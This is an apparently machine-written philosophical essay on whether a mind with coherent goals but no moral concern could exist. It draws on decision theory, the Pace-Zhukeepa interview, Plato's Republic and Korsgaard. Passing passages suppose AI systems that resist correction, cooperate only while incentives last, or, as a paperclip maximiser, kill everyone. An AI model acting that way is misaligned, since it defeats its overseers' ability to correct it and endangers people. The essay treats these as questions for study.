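# Can a Mind with Fully Coherent Goals and No Human Moral Psychology Exist?

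## What the question asks

Most people care, at least a little, about how others fare. They wince at a stranger's injury, feel bad after breaking a promise and mind what the neighbours think. Philosophers and theologians have long disagreed about whether a mind could lack all of this and still be clear about what it wants, consistent in pursuing it and content to stay as it is. Some hold that no such mind could exist, or that one could exist only by mistake. Others hold that such a mind could be fully rational and consistent, and that sympathy is a human trait that other minds need not share. The debate goes back at least to Plato's portrait of the tyrant, continued in Christian thought about the devil, and has returned with artificial intelligence. It matters to religion and ethics because many accounts of why people should cooperate rely on the hope that a ruthless agent would change its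 mind if it saw things clearly enough.

To test that hope one has to know what it takes for goals to be coherent, and what exactly the ruthless mind would lack.

### Coherent goals

An agent has coherent goals if its preferences do not contradict one another, so that it can act on all of them without working against itself. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, has an exact version of this idea, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Their agent chooses among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome is a lottery with one prize.) Write A ≼ B for "the agent likes B at least as much as A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms:

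1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two options.
2. Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
4. Independence: if A ≼ B, then mixing the same third option C into both, in the same proportion, leaves the order as it was.

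Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives every outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To get the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the number for each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

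Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, we can assign utilities of 0 to Amsterdam, 3/4 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. "Utility" here is only a record of what the agent prefers, and it need not have anything to do with pleasure or anyone's good.

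The best-known argument that an agent should obey the axioms is the money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean in 1955 has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate, and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige means giving up only a little salary. But the candidate also prefers assistant to full, because the salary difference between those two is large. These preferences form a cycle, and the dean charges 20 dollars for each swap.

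| Trade | Candidate gives up | Candidate receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship | Assistant professorship | 20 dollars |
| 2 | Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | 40 dollars |
| 3 | Associate professorship | Full professorship | 60 dollars |

The candidate considers each of the three trades an improvement but ends up with the original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can then repeat the trades.

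One objection is that a candidate who knew the whole scheme in advance would take the first trade and refuse the second, seeing where it led. Gustafsson accepts this and reorders the offers so that foresight leads the candidate to pay. In the new version, the dean first asks for 20 dollars to close the matter at once, with the candidate keeping the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would swap the full professorship for the assistant post. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the candidate would take associate. That makes the opening offer a choice between the full professorship less 20 dollars and the associate post, and the candidate pays, even though refusing all three offers would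 have kept the full professorship for free.

Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity only something that is almost a money pump. Other philosophers doubt more of these axioms. Completeness, for instance, requires a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and it is not obviously irrational to have none. But these doubts are little help to anyone who hopes that coherence will exclude a ruthless mind, because dropping an axiom can only add to the sets of preferences that count as coherent.

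### A coherent wish for suffering

Take an agent that wants only one thing, which is for everyone else to suffer. Let s₁(o), s₂(o) and so on be the amounts that each other person suffers in outcome o, and let the agent's utility be the total:

u(o) = s₁(o) + s₂(o) + … + sₙ(o)

The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total. Each axiom then follows from ordinary arithmetic.

- Completeness holds because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other.
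- Transitivity holds because "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers, so no circle can form and the dean has nothing to sell.
- Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture of A and C slides smoothly from one value to the other as p changes, and must pass through B's on the way. If A, B and C have utilities 0, 30 and 100, the agent is indifferent at p = 0.7, since 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.
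- Independence holds because mixing in C multiplies both sides of an inequality by the same p and then adds the same amount to both, which cannot reverse it.

The proof works equally well if s stands for happiness, or the number of buttons in the world, instead of suffering. A perfectly benevolent agent would also face the objection that nobody can measure suffering on a single scale. Formal coherence therefore does not restrict what an agent wants. Thoma makes the general point in *Decision Theory* that expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe ends, so anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves needs a further theory.

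The four axioms forbid very little without a modest judgement about what is worth caring about. Any circle of preferences disappears if the agent may describe outcomes finely enough, since "the full professorship when the alternative was the associate post" can count as a different outcome from "the full professorship when the alternative was the assistant post". Thoma reports the remedy of the philosopher John Broome, who adds rational requirements of indifference, under which no rational agent may care about certain differences between outcomes. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule. A critic of the suffering-lover could try to extend this judgement, but would have to show that reason forbids preferring more suffering to less. That is the point in dispute, and the four axioms do not establish it, so any argument against such a mind needs a further premise.

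### What such a mind would lack

Human moral psychology is the set of motives that normally make people care about others and about norms. It has several parts, and a mind might have some without the rest. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels, while cognitive empathy is knowing what they feel. A good interrogator needs a lot of cognitive empathy and may work better without affective empathy. Guilt is distress at having done wrong, and it can push a person to confess or make amends even when nobody else has noticed. A sense of fairness concerns how benefits and burdens are shared, and it can lead someone to turn down a profitable bargain because it is lopsided. The wish for approval concerns other people's opinions rather than their welfare, and it has little influence on acts that nobody will hear about.

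Several of these motives can produce the same conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) notes that a person may do what she thinks right because she wants her neighbours' good opinion, to advance her own interests, or to promote the welfare of people who matter to her. Only the last is intrinsic concern, which means caring about another's good for its own sake. Cooperating only because it serves one's other goals is instrumental cooperation. Suppose two business partners keep honest books for twenty years, one out of affection for her partner and the other because fraud would be ruinous if discovered. Nobody could tell from the accounts which partner had which motive. Their conduct would differ once they could empty the account with no chance of discovery. A mind with no moral psychology might therefore be an excellent colleague as long as the incentives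 lasted, so good behaviour under those incentives is weak evidence of concern.

A mind can also depart from the human pattern in different directions. Let W(o) stand for how well others fare in an outcome and v(o) for everything else the agent wants, and suppose its utility is

u(o) = w × W(o) + v(o)

The agent satisfies the axioms whatever the value of w. If w is above zero, the agent has some intrinsic concern for others. If w is exactly zero, it has no moral motives, and other people matter to it only so far as they help or hinder v. If w is below zero, it will give up some v to harm others.

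Writers on evil tend to divide along this line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* describes some who look for a motive that is present, such as Hillel Steiner, who holds that evil action consists in taking pleasure in doing wrong. Others look for something missing, such as Adam Morton, who holds that the evildoer lacks the normal barriers against even considering harming or humiliating someone. Torturing a person for fun seems far worse than telling the truth merely to gain a good reputation, which suggests only a will "lacking in moral goodness". Reversal can take two forms, wanting people to be hurt and wanting to do wrong because it is wrong. Augustine confessed to the second when he wrote about stealing pears, though Kant thought that only a devil was capable of it.

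No value of w describes a mind with different moral motives, in which something plays the role morality plays in human life but has different content. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes fictional beings, invented by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose word for "good" translates as "to eat children". They might feel guilty about sparing a child. An argument against one of these kinds of mind may not apply to the others. For example, if hatred wears out the person who feels it, that counts against a mind with reversed motives but is irrelevant to one that is merely indifferent.

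### Five meanings of "anti-natural"

People who think such minds are impossible sometimes call them "anti-natural". In Pace and Zhukeepa's *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion* (2024), Zhukeepa uses the word for a contentedly evil being. Writers on AI alignment also apply it to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility anti-natural on the grounds that it runs counter to the machinery of general intelligence. Someone who calls a mind without human moral psychology anti-natural could be making any of five claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

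1. The mind is contradictory, like a triangle with four sides. To support this, one would have to derive an inconsistency from what it means to want something, or to judge something wrong. A single consistent description refutes it, and the suffering function above already refutes any version that appeals to preferences alone. The usual extra premise is motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby at least somewhat moved not to do it. *Moral Motivation* calls the apparent counterexample the amoralist: a rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements and is utterly indifferent to them. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* treats internalism as a conceptual truth, one that holds in virtue of what moral words mean. Even if that is right, it excludes only a mind that makes sincere moral judgements and stays unmoved.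 A mind that makes no moral judgements slips past.

2. The mind is mistaken. It can exist, but it gets something wrong. Support would have to come from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, together with some reason to think that the mind's goals involve a false belief or ignore a real reason. The claim fails if there are no moral truths, or if wanting is not the sort of thing that can be in error.

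3. The mind is unstable. An agent's goals are reflectively stable if it would keep them after thinking them through with full information and the power to change them, and on this claim the ruthless agent would not. A defender needs to show how reflection would dislodge the goals, perhaps by exposing a false belief on which they rest. An agent that reflected under those conditions and carried on would be a counterexample. The coherence axioms are silent here, because they constrain preferences at a time and not what becomes of them later.

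4. The mind is hard to produce. Evolution, upbringing or training seldom yields one. The evidence is the track record of the process in question, and a process that turned out such minds regularly would refute the claim for that process. A result about mammals need not carry over to software. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, leaves this largely open: Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, presents it as a claim about which designs are possible, not about which ones anybody would want to build.

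5. The mind is outcompeted. It can arise and keep its goals, but it loses to agents that care about one another. This would follow if others could detect such a mind and shut it out, or if real concern made possible some form of cooperation that calculation cannot match. It would be false if instrumental cooperation did just as well, or if the mind were powerful enough to need no partners.

Philosophers also distinguish kinds of impossibility. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, there is considerable debate over whether amoralists are possible logically (without contradiction), metaphysically (given the real natures of things) or nomologically (under the actual laws of nature). The claim that they are logically impossible belongs with the charge of contradiction. The claim that they are nomologically impossible is closer to the most extreme version of the fourth claim,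 that no process in the actual world could ever make one.

The claim that a mind is mistaken about good and evil is easily confused with the claim that it is unstable, because a clear thinker might be expected to notice the mistake and give it up. J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective values, thought that if there were any, whoever knew the good would pursue it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral motivation points out, moral realists need not agree. They can hold that cruelty is wrong and that an agent with an unfortunate enough make-up could grasp this and remain unmoved. On that view, the mind is in error and may stay so for as long as it exists.

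Which claim is true also affects what anyone could do about such a mind. If it is unstable, patient argument might change its goals. If it is only mistaken, that does not protect its victims. If it merely tends to lose, they are safe only as long as the conditions that make it lose last.

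## A villain who stays evil on reflection

In Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry and Voldemort have a long talk about how Voldemort lives. Voldemort admits that he has neglected kindness and resolves to try it more often, since it will sometimes get him what he wants. He also expects to keep killing people, because that is how he wants to be.

Ben Pace raised this example on 20 April 2024, in the third of the four conversations that make up his interview with Zhukeepa, the pen name of Alex Zhu. Zhu had spent several years looking for a common core in the world's religions because he thought it would help with AI alignment. Pace thinks most religions do harm. He asked whether a person could value hurting people as an end in itself. Zhu answered that this was anti-natural, and he said the same when Pace brought up Voldemort. He called the point a crux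 for his account of religion, meaning that he would have to revise the account if he were wrong about it.

Pace also suggested how a mind could get there. It makes itself slightly crueler, likes the result and repeats the process until any small step back looks like a loss and a betrayal of what it has become. A villain like this has coherent goals, and his new kindness is instrumental cooperation. It is less clear whether his goals are reflectively stable. He may be like someone on a low hill who finds that every step leads down, even if there is a mountain a few miles away. If Voldemort has only ever compared himself with slightly kinder versions of himself, he has not thought his goals through with full information, and Zhukeepa could say that he is stuck.

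### Evil as a mistake

Zhukeepa thinks that evil comes from trauma that people have come to mistake for their own character. In the podcast interview *AI Alignment and the Distributed Second Coming of Christ*, he bases this partly on a session in which a bodyworker held him like a baby. He felt a deep sadness leave him, along with a weight he had carried for as long as he could remember. He concluded that people's considered values might rest on trauma from before they could form lasting memories. If that is right, someone could examine himself honestly and still miss the cause of what he wants. Zhukeepa believes roughly this about anyone who endorses being evil, which would include Voldemort.

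Pace offered an example that supports this view. Suppose someone hurts you, and nobody notices or makes amends. Later you are on the other side of the same situation, with someone who expects you to be nice. You hurt them and think of it as teaching them how the world works, but to them it looks like random cruelty. Pace found this frightening because each unpunished breach of a norm could lead to another, until the norm dissolves. He also saw something noble in the impulse, a wish to set things straight. But that means the person in the example still has a sense of fairness and has drawn a terrible lesson from it. The example shows how someone with human moral psychology can become cruel, and leaves open whether a mind without it could be cruel.

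Zhukeepa calls his position a mistake theory of evil. He thinks people who do harm would want something compatible with what their victims want if they understood their own situation, so the right response is to find their error. He contrasts this with a conflict theory, in which the two sides want incompatible things and one has to win. Zhukeepa still thinks people sometimes have to fight back. He compares evil to a tumour whose cells would like to rejoin the body but do not know how, and he accepts that doctors sometimes have to kill such cells because they cannot yet correct them. He advises turning the other cheek when you are strong enough to do so safely, since this gives the attacker room to notice the mistake.

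He illustrates this with a story about Muhammad, who was resting under a tree when an enemy raised a sword over him and asked who would protect him now. Muhammad replied that God would, so calmly that the man dropped the sword. Muhammad picked it up and asked him the same question. The man said nobody would, and Muhammad put the sword down and told him that the same God would protect him. The man converted. Pace objected that most people who tried this would die.

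The hardest case for mistake theory in the conversation is a more ordinary one, the pathological liar. Zhukeepa had met several who grew up in Eastern Europe, where he believes lying was a common way to survive under Soviet rule. He was angry with them at first, then saw that their lying wasn't personal, and finally felt sorry for them, because someone who lies all the time cannot trust other people or even their own beliefs. Pace asked about people who were liars from the start. Zhukeepa granted that they might exist and compared them to someone born without a limb, except that their defect is a false belief that living as a liar is better.

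If a liar by upbringing and a liar by birth are both mistaken, the argument no longer depends on a history of injury.

"Mistaken" then means only that liars live worse than they could, by a standard they may not share. For this reason, a reader who commented under the transcript distrusted this use of the word. The reader thought there could be a sociopath who likes being one, thinks it would be worse to be like everyone else, and may be right by their own coherent standards. The reader added that many asexual people see nothing they would want in sexual desire, while most other people would never give theirs up. Zhukeepa had said that sociopaths tend to be miserable. Another comment says this was true of Stalin but is probably not true of most people with the clinical condition, which is a question that evidence on psychopathy could help answer.

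Pace complained that Zhukeepa seemed to believe in a good person underneath the bad parts, whereas Pace saw only a person with various parts, some of them bad. Zhukeepa replied that both theories are self-fulfilling prophecies, and that mistake theory wins more often because it gives you more ways of dealing with people. One commenter liked the attitude but thought Zhukeepa had dodged the question of which theory is more accurate, and set out three models. In all three, nearly everyone carries some trauma and reacts badly because of it, but the models differ over what remains once the trauma has gone. They therefore give different predictions about Voldemort.

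| What lies beneath the trauma | What healing would do to Voldemort |
|---|---|
| A forgotten love for all beings | He would stop wanting to kill |
| A rational pursuit of one's personal and genetic interests | He would become calmer and kill only when it paid |
| A fairly random jumble of evolved adaptations | It would depend on what his jumble contained |

Zhukeepa's argument works only under the model with universal love at the bottom. His own experience is weak evidence for that model, since a man who feels more love for his family after healing may have been affectionate all along. Even if mistake theory works well as a way of treating people, that would not settle the matter, because a selfish optimiser also responds well to a generous offer when he benefits from it.

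### What the cancer experiments support

The comparison with tumours comes from the work of Michael Levin, a biologist who studies electrical signalling between cells. As Zhukeepa tells it, this signalling works like software running on top of DNA, and cancerous cells have dropped out of the network. Levin reconnected cells that were pre-cancerous or slightly cancerous, and they stopped behaving like cancer. His laboratory also put cancer-causing genes into frog embryos, which developed tumour-like growths whose cells had an abnormal voltage across their membranes. When the researchers added ion channels that brought the voltage back towards normal, fewer growths formed, even though the genes were still there. Zhukeepa thinks healing a trauma is similar, because it connects a walled-off memory with the rest of the mind.

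The experiments support part of what he says. They show that destructive behaviour can depend on signals as well as on a built-in defect, so restoring the signals may be enough to change it. The same could plausibly be true of a person who became cruel through isolation. But a tumour cell descends from cells that belonged to the body, and it still has the machinery for cooperating with its neighbours. A mind that never had moral motives would have none to restore. The cells in Zhukeepa's account were also only slightly cancerous, while Pace asked about people who are very far gone.

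A tumour may not be a good model of error either. Pace called it an "utter idiot" because it dies with the body it kills, but Voldemort can outlive his victims. And if the cells still carry the cancer genes when they behave well, they resemble a ruthless agent under good incentives at least as much as one that has recognised its error.

The cells did not stop being cancerous because of an argument. Pace said that you could rearrange an evil person's atoms to get a good person, but it would not be the same person. Zhukeepa asked whether a cancer would still be there if someone rearranged its atoms into a normal cell. Pace replied that cancers have no personal identity, and Zhukeepa answered that Buddhists consider most of our ideas about personal identity confused. That answer is also a problem for Zhukeepa, because the claim that Voldemort would come to see his mistake requires that the person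 who sees it is still Voldemort in some sense, and not a replacement.

Levin also directly connected biology with Buddhism in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence* (2022), written with Thomas Doctor, Olaf Witkowski and others. In their account, an agent is under stress when the world differs from its goals, and care is its concern to relieve stress. How far an agent's care can extend in space and time is a measure of its intelligence. A bacterium deals with its immediate surroundings, while a human being can work towards something that will happen after they die. The bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient life, has the widest goal of all, and they propose this vow as a design principle for intelligent systems.

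Even if greater intelligence needs wider "care" in this technical sense, that doesn't rule out a brilliant villain, because such care need not be compassion or intrinsic concern. The agent that wants everyone to suffer has goals about every sentient being, just as the bodhisattva does, and would have to follow their fortunes just as closely. A more modest claim about origins remains, which is that large minds have often formed when smaller agents, such as cells, began to pursue goals together. This might make a ruthless intelligence harder to produce by such a route, but it wouldn't make one less coherent.

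### An error that could last for ever

When Pace pressed him on the case of Voldemort, Zhukeepa said that such an entity would be mistaken, but conceded that it might hold its mistaken beliefs for as long as it exists. So on his view a contentedly evil being is possible, and he uses "anti-natural" here to mean that such a being is in error.

In the podcast, Zhukeepa goes further and says that a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, could not fill the universe with them without first realising that it was confused and that morality required something else. It might still kill everyone before it realised this. He is claiming that such a mind is unstable. His two statements are compatible if only limited minds can stay mistaken for ever, so that Voldemort might never notice his error but a superintelligence would. Zhukeepa would then need to show what greater intelligence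 would let it discover.

He offers an analogy with arithmetic. He thinks a superintelligence could not go on believing that 51 is prime, though he notes that Yudkowsky seems to disagree even about this. Since 51 is 3 × 17, the belief would contradict others whenever the agent divided 51 by 3 or laid out 51 tiles in three equal rows. The agent would need more and more elaborate exceptions to keep the belief.

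It is hard to find a corresponding collision in Voldemort's case. With enough cognitive empathy he can predict exactly how much his victims will suffer, and wanting them to suffer does not commit him to a prediction that could fail. The analogy works only if wanting something is partly a guess about what is good, as Zhukeepa believes. He says people have the values they have because they became sensitive to the fundamental structure of the universe and began to approximate it. On this view cruelty is a bad approximation, but the comparison with 51 is informative only to someone who already accepts this kind of moral realism.

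Zhukeepa argues for bringing facts and values together. Philosophers often hold that no statement about what is the case implies anything about what ought to be. He replies that nothing is the case independently of any observer, and that every conscious observer has some implicit "ought" bound up with its existence. Both premises are disputable, but even if they are true, they show only that Harry and Voldemort each have an "ought", not that they have the same one.

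### What forgiveness needs

Zhukeepa's religious hopes depend on this disagreement in several ways, beginning with forgiveness. On the cross, Jesus asks God to forgive his killers, "for they know not what they do". Pace observed that this includes a factual claim about the killers as well as a decision to forgive them. Zhukeepa agreed, and he thinks of forgiveness as a move from conflict theory to mistake theory. He learned to forgive himself this way for things he had done in relationships that he considered unforgivable. He traced them to how his mother had treated him as a teenager, and then to how her own mother had treated her. Once the pattern seemed impersonal, he could stop condemning himself and look for its causes. If Voldemort knows perfectly well what he is doing, his evil can't be explained as a mistake in this way.

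Pace defended another kind of forgiveness. He wanted to be a conflict theorist who can forgive enemies, even if this fixes nothing and the conflict goes on. Earlier in the conversation he had described an apology as acknowledging a debt, which the injured person may then choose to forgive. A lender can cancel a debt that someone ran up knowingly, and still refuse to lend them more. This kind of forgiveness does not require the wrongdoer to be ignorant. It may even suit the knowing wrongdoer better, because we tend to excuse people who did not understand, which leaves less to forgive.

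Zhukeepa thought this was consistent with his own view. He also said that, with today's technology, he would act much the same if he saw a pathological liar as mistaken, except that he might be more attuned to the liar's suffering. So a Christian who gave up Zhukeepa's theory could still love enemies and refuse revenge, but would lose the assurance that every enemy would eventually be grateful.

Zhukeepa also thinks cooperation follows something like universal laws. In the podcast, he argues that agents should act as if they did not know which being they were going to be, and that agents who can recognise this disposition in one another will coordinate better, to the benefit of each. He believes the principle that makes him nice to ants would also make a superintelligence nice to humans. Divia Eden, one of the hosts, pointed out that an ant will not help him in return. Zhukeepa then appealed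 to a claim he considers more deeply true, that ants and people are all the same consciousness.

Without that metaphysical premise, the argument covers only agents that can recognise and reward one another. That still includes a great many agents, and Voldemort might join them as long as it benefited him. But the argument gives him no reason to spare anyone too weak to matter to him. A commenter on the interview asked for evidence that "enlightened" people cooperate better on a large scale, and suggested that laws, nation states and well-designed institutions, which don't require everyone to be good deep down, might do more.

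In the fourth conversation Zhukeepa described a preference synthesiser, a technology for combining people's preferences. Like the blind men in the parable who each touch a different part of an elephant, people with conflicting views of how to run society might each have part of the answer. The synthesiser would work out the whole answer and explain it to each of them in a way they could accept. A colleague of Pace's was building an app based on a similar but more modest idea, which chats with a group of friends about what they like and then sends them all to one restaurant. Zhukeepa's version relies on something like moral realism. He thinks that all values can ultimately be reconciled, although reconciling some of them might take too many resources in practice.

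The difficulty shows up in a simple case. Let W be the welfare of the people in a village, and suppose that they want W to be as high as possible. If Voldemort wants only to make them miserable, his utility is

u = −W

Any plan that the villagers prefer is then worse for him, and any plan that he prefers is worse for them. There is no hidden elephant for the synthesiser to find. Now suppose that he also wants some other thing, such as magical knowledge, and let v be how much of it he has:

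u = v − W

A plan that raises v by 5 and W by 3 leaves him better off by 2 and the villagers better off by 3. Both sides would accept this bargain. It doesn't change his values, so the villagers would do well to ask what he intends to do with the knowledge.

A society could therefore reach agreements with many ruthless agents without reconciling their values with everyone else's. Zhukeepa hopes that people who can coordinate through the synthesiser will outcompete those who will not cooperate. Pace remarked that the word "out-compete" often hides a lot of complexity, including starting countries and winning wars. This outcome also depends on the ruthless being weaker than the people who reconcile their preferences.

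Religious pluralism would lose less. Pluralists, as Zhukeepa describes them, regard their own religion as one path among many to the same truth. Christians and Buddhists who find that they have a great deal in common can learn from one another and work together whatever Voldemort is like, just as people can share a language without every possible mind being able to speak it. What would fall is Zhukeepa's more ambitious hope that the common core holds for any mind at all. (Religious traditions themselves disagree about whether some beings are beyond saving.)

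### Trust and deep atheism

Carlsmith calls the outlook most opposed to Zhukeepa's "deep atheism". It goes beyond shallow atheism, which denies that there is an all-powerful and perfectly good God, and withholds trust from much more, including nature and bare intelligence. He finds it above all in Yudkowsky's writing. He connects spirituality with the opposite attitude, a feeling that reality is at bottom something to welcome and rely on, which people can have without believing in a creator. Zhukeepa's attempt to let go of all resentment towards anything in reality is spiritual in this sense.

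Yudkowsky's evidence against trusting nature includes parasitic wasps, whose larvae eat their way out of living caterpillars, and old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. These are good reasons to doubt that nature is kind, but they are not very relevant to Zhukeepa, because a wasp larva has never reflected on its goals and so cannot show where reflection leads. Yudkowsky uses fiction to depict a mind that does reflect. His child-eating aliens endorse their morality when they think about it, and they kept it when they became able to change it. Like Voldemort, they show that people can tell a consistent-sounding story about such a mind. A mistake theorist can reply that Yudkowsky decided what the aliens would conclude.

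Carlsmith distinguishes refusing to rule out a possibility merely because it would be horrible from judging, on evidence, how far to trust some particular thing, such as a parent or an institution. He thinks Yudkowsky tends to mix the two. Someone who refuses to rule out horrors could still discover that they are in little danger and that the people around them are sane. Carlsmith also relays the writer Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses up resources and that the mere possibility of danger does not justify it.

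Pace's position is close to this. He told Zhukeepa that he was all for hope and believing in people, but objected only to assuming in principle that everyone can get better. He can give most people the benefit of the doubt because he can see that they have affections and scruples. Voldemort, by contrast, has a record of murder and has announced that he will continue.

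## Plato's robbers and the tyrant

Voldemort gets a great deal done, and to Plato this would have meant that some justice remained in him. In the first book of the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who thinks that injustice pays if you practise it on a large enough scale. Thrasymachus admires men who can subdue whole cities and has little interest in pickpockets. Socrates asks him whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could achieve anything together if its members kept wronging one another. Thrasymachus agrees that it could not, and Socrates builds the rest of his argument on that answer:

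1. A group whose members wrong one another cannot act together.
2. This is because injustice breeds hatred and faction wherever it occurs, whether among many people or between two.
3. Injustice has the same effect inside a single person.
4. So injustice sets a person against himself and leaves him unable to accomplish anything.
5. Wicked people who do accomplish something must therefore have some justice in them, and a completely unjust person could not act at all.

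This is a version of the claim that a ruthless mind is contradictory. A completely unjust agent would not be an agent, because its parts could not work together long enough to act.

Thrasymachus accepts the third premise indifferently, having already warned Socrates that he will nod along as people do when old women tell stories. The premise needs more support than his agreement. Shorey notes in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* that Aristotle wondered whether a man can wrong himself, and that the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus thought the expression "wronging oneself" absurd.

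The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains the theory of the soul that Plato gives later in the *Republic*. A thirsty man may refuse a drink because he thinks it would be bad for him. He then has opposite attitudes to the same drink at the same time, and Socrates holds that this is possible only if the attitudes belong to different parts of him. Leontius, who was furious with himself for wanting to stare at corpses, shows that anger can oppose desire too. Socrates concludes that the soul consists of reason, spirit (which loves honour) and appetite. Each part has its own beliefs and desires, so the parts can conflict much as robbers do.

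But even if people do have such parts, the robbers are a strange example. A band of robbers breaks up when its members cheat one another, not when they rob travellers, which is the band's purpose. The corresponding claim about one person is that someone whose parts wrong one another cannot act, which implies nothing about how that person treats others. John Locke, whom Shorey quotes, thought that robbers keep faith with one another only as a rule of convenience, which would make their cooperation instrumental.

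### The tyrant's appetites

In the ninth book of *The Republic*, Plato describes a man with a tyrant's soul, who is less able than anyone to do what he wants. He is full of remorse and always goaded, as if by a gadfly. Plato says his life gets worse if he also comes to rule a city, because he then has to flatter the vilest people and spend his whole life in fear.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these miseries all arise because the tyrant's appetite is limitless, so any chance object can set off a new desire. He cannot satisfy all his desires, because some are too difficult and others conflict. The unsatisfied ones persist, so he regrets what he has failed to get and fears that he will probably fail to get what he wants next.

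This is a convincing portrait of an addict but a less convincing one of every ruthless person, because the tyrant's trouble comes from the number and wildness of his desires and would be much the same whatever he desired. He does have a master passion, but in Plato's *Republic* (1930) it protects his idle and spendthrift appetites. The portrait would not fit a villain whose master passion suppressed his other appetites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who lives for honour or money can escape regret, frustration and fear, given a careful education, limited options and an orderly society. Plato's philosopher is more secure, because she wants to do whatever is best, and some best course is nearly always open to her.

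The same is true of the imaginary agent that wants everyone to suffer. Whatever its circumstances, it can choose whichever of its options has the highest expected total of suffering. It need not feel frustrated that other options were never available.

### Sachs's objection

In "A Fallacy in Plato's Republic" (1963), David Sachs famously objected that Plato had not shown that inner order leads to good conduct. Penner, in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by ‘Justice’*, breaks the argument that Sachs attacked into three steps: people with orderly souls are happier than people without them; therefore the just are happier than the unjust; therefore Thrasymachus is wrong to think that successful criminals are happier than the just. The second step follows only if "just" means having an orderly soul, but Thrasymachus was talking about people who do not steal or cheat. In a passage reproduced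 by the blog *a community of parts* (2023), Sachs says that Plato could at most claim that his just man would not commit crimes in a "foolish, unintelligent, cowardly, or uncontrolled way". This leaves open the possibility that he would commit them intelligently and with self-control.

The blog post *Minding the Gap* (2005) argues that Plato must show both that people with orderly souls behave justly and that people who behave justly have orderly souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia requires only the first, since some people do right for the wrong reasons. Even the first is hard to show, because justice in the *Republic* includes helping friends and respecting parents as well as leaving other people's property alone. Socrates only suggests, without much argument, that orderly people avoid wrongdoing, and it might take a great deal of psychological research to find out whether they do. He offers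 nothing at that point to show that they would help anyone.

One reply appeals to the knowledge of the form of the good that philosophers gain in the middle books of the *Republic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes this form to be unity, and some scholars think a philosopher who loved this order would want to create more of it in the world, and so would benefit other people. But a person can love order without loving the people who live in it. Socrates also says eight times that the ideal city will have to compel its philosophers to rule, so their knowledge does not seem to make them eager to serve.

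A better reply appeals to early education. Plato's guardians learn to love what is fine and hate what is shameful before they are old enough to understand why. If everyone with a harmonious soul has had this education, then everyone with a harmonious soul will also behave well. Plato may have meant this. But this reply gives up the general claim about minds, because the concern for justice comes from the education and harmony only preserves it, so a mind with a different upbringing might be equally harmonious and quite ruthless.

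Penner rejects Sachs's assumption about meaning. Greek parents who spoke of the Sacred Disease believed that a spirit had possessed their child, but they wanted help with whatever the illness really was. If it was epilepsy, a doctor who treated the brain would have been treating the illness they meant. Thrasymachus was likewise asking about whatever justice really is, and Plato could answer with a surprising account of it. This answers the charge of fallacy, provided that Plato's account is true. But Penner also thinks that justice, as Plato understands it, is self-interested and not a moral virtue. On this reading, to be just is to be good at securing one's own happiness, so knowing that a stranger is just would give a traveller little assurance of safety.

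### Korsgaard on acting as a whole person

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard rebuilt Plato's argument in an article, *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), and a book, *Self-Constitution* (2009). She wanted to know what makes a movement somebody's action. In what she calls the Combat Model, which she finds in David Hume, reason and passion fight for control and the winner moves the person. In the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, appetite makes a proposal and reason decides whether to adopt it, so the decision belongs to the whole person. On this view, someone who is merely overpowered by a craving has not fully acted.

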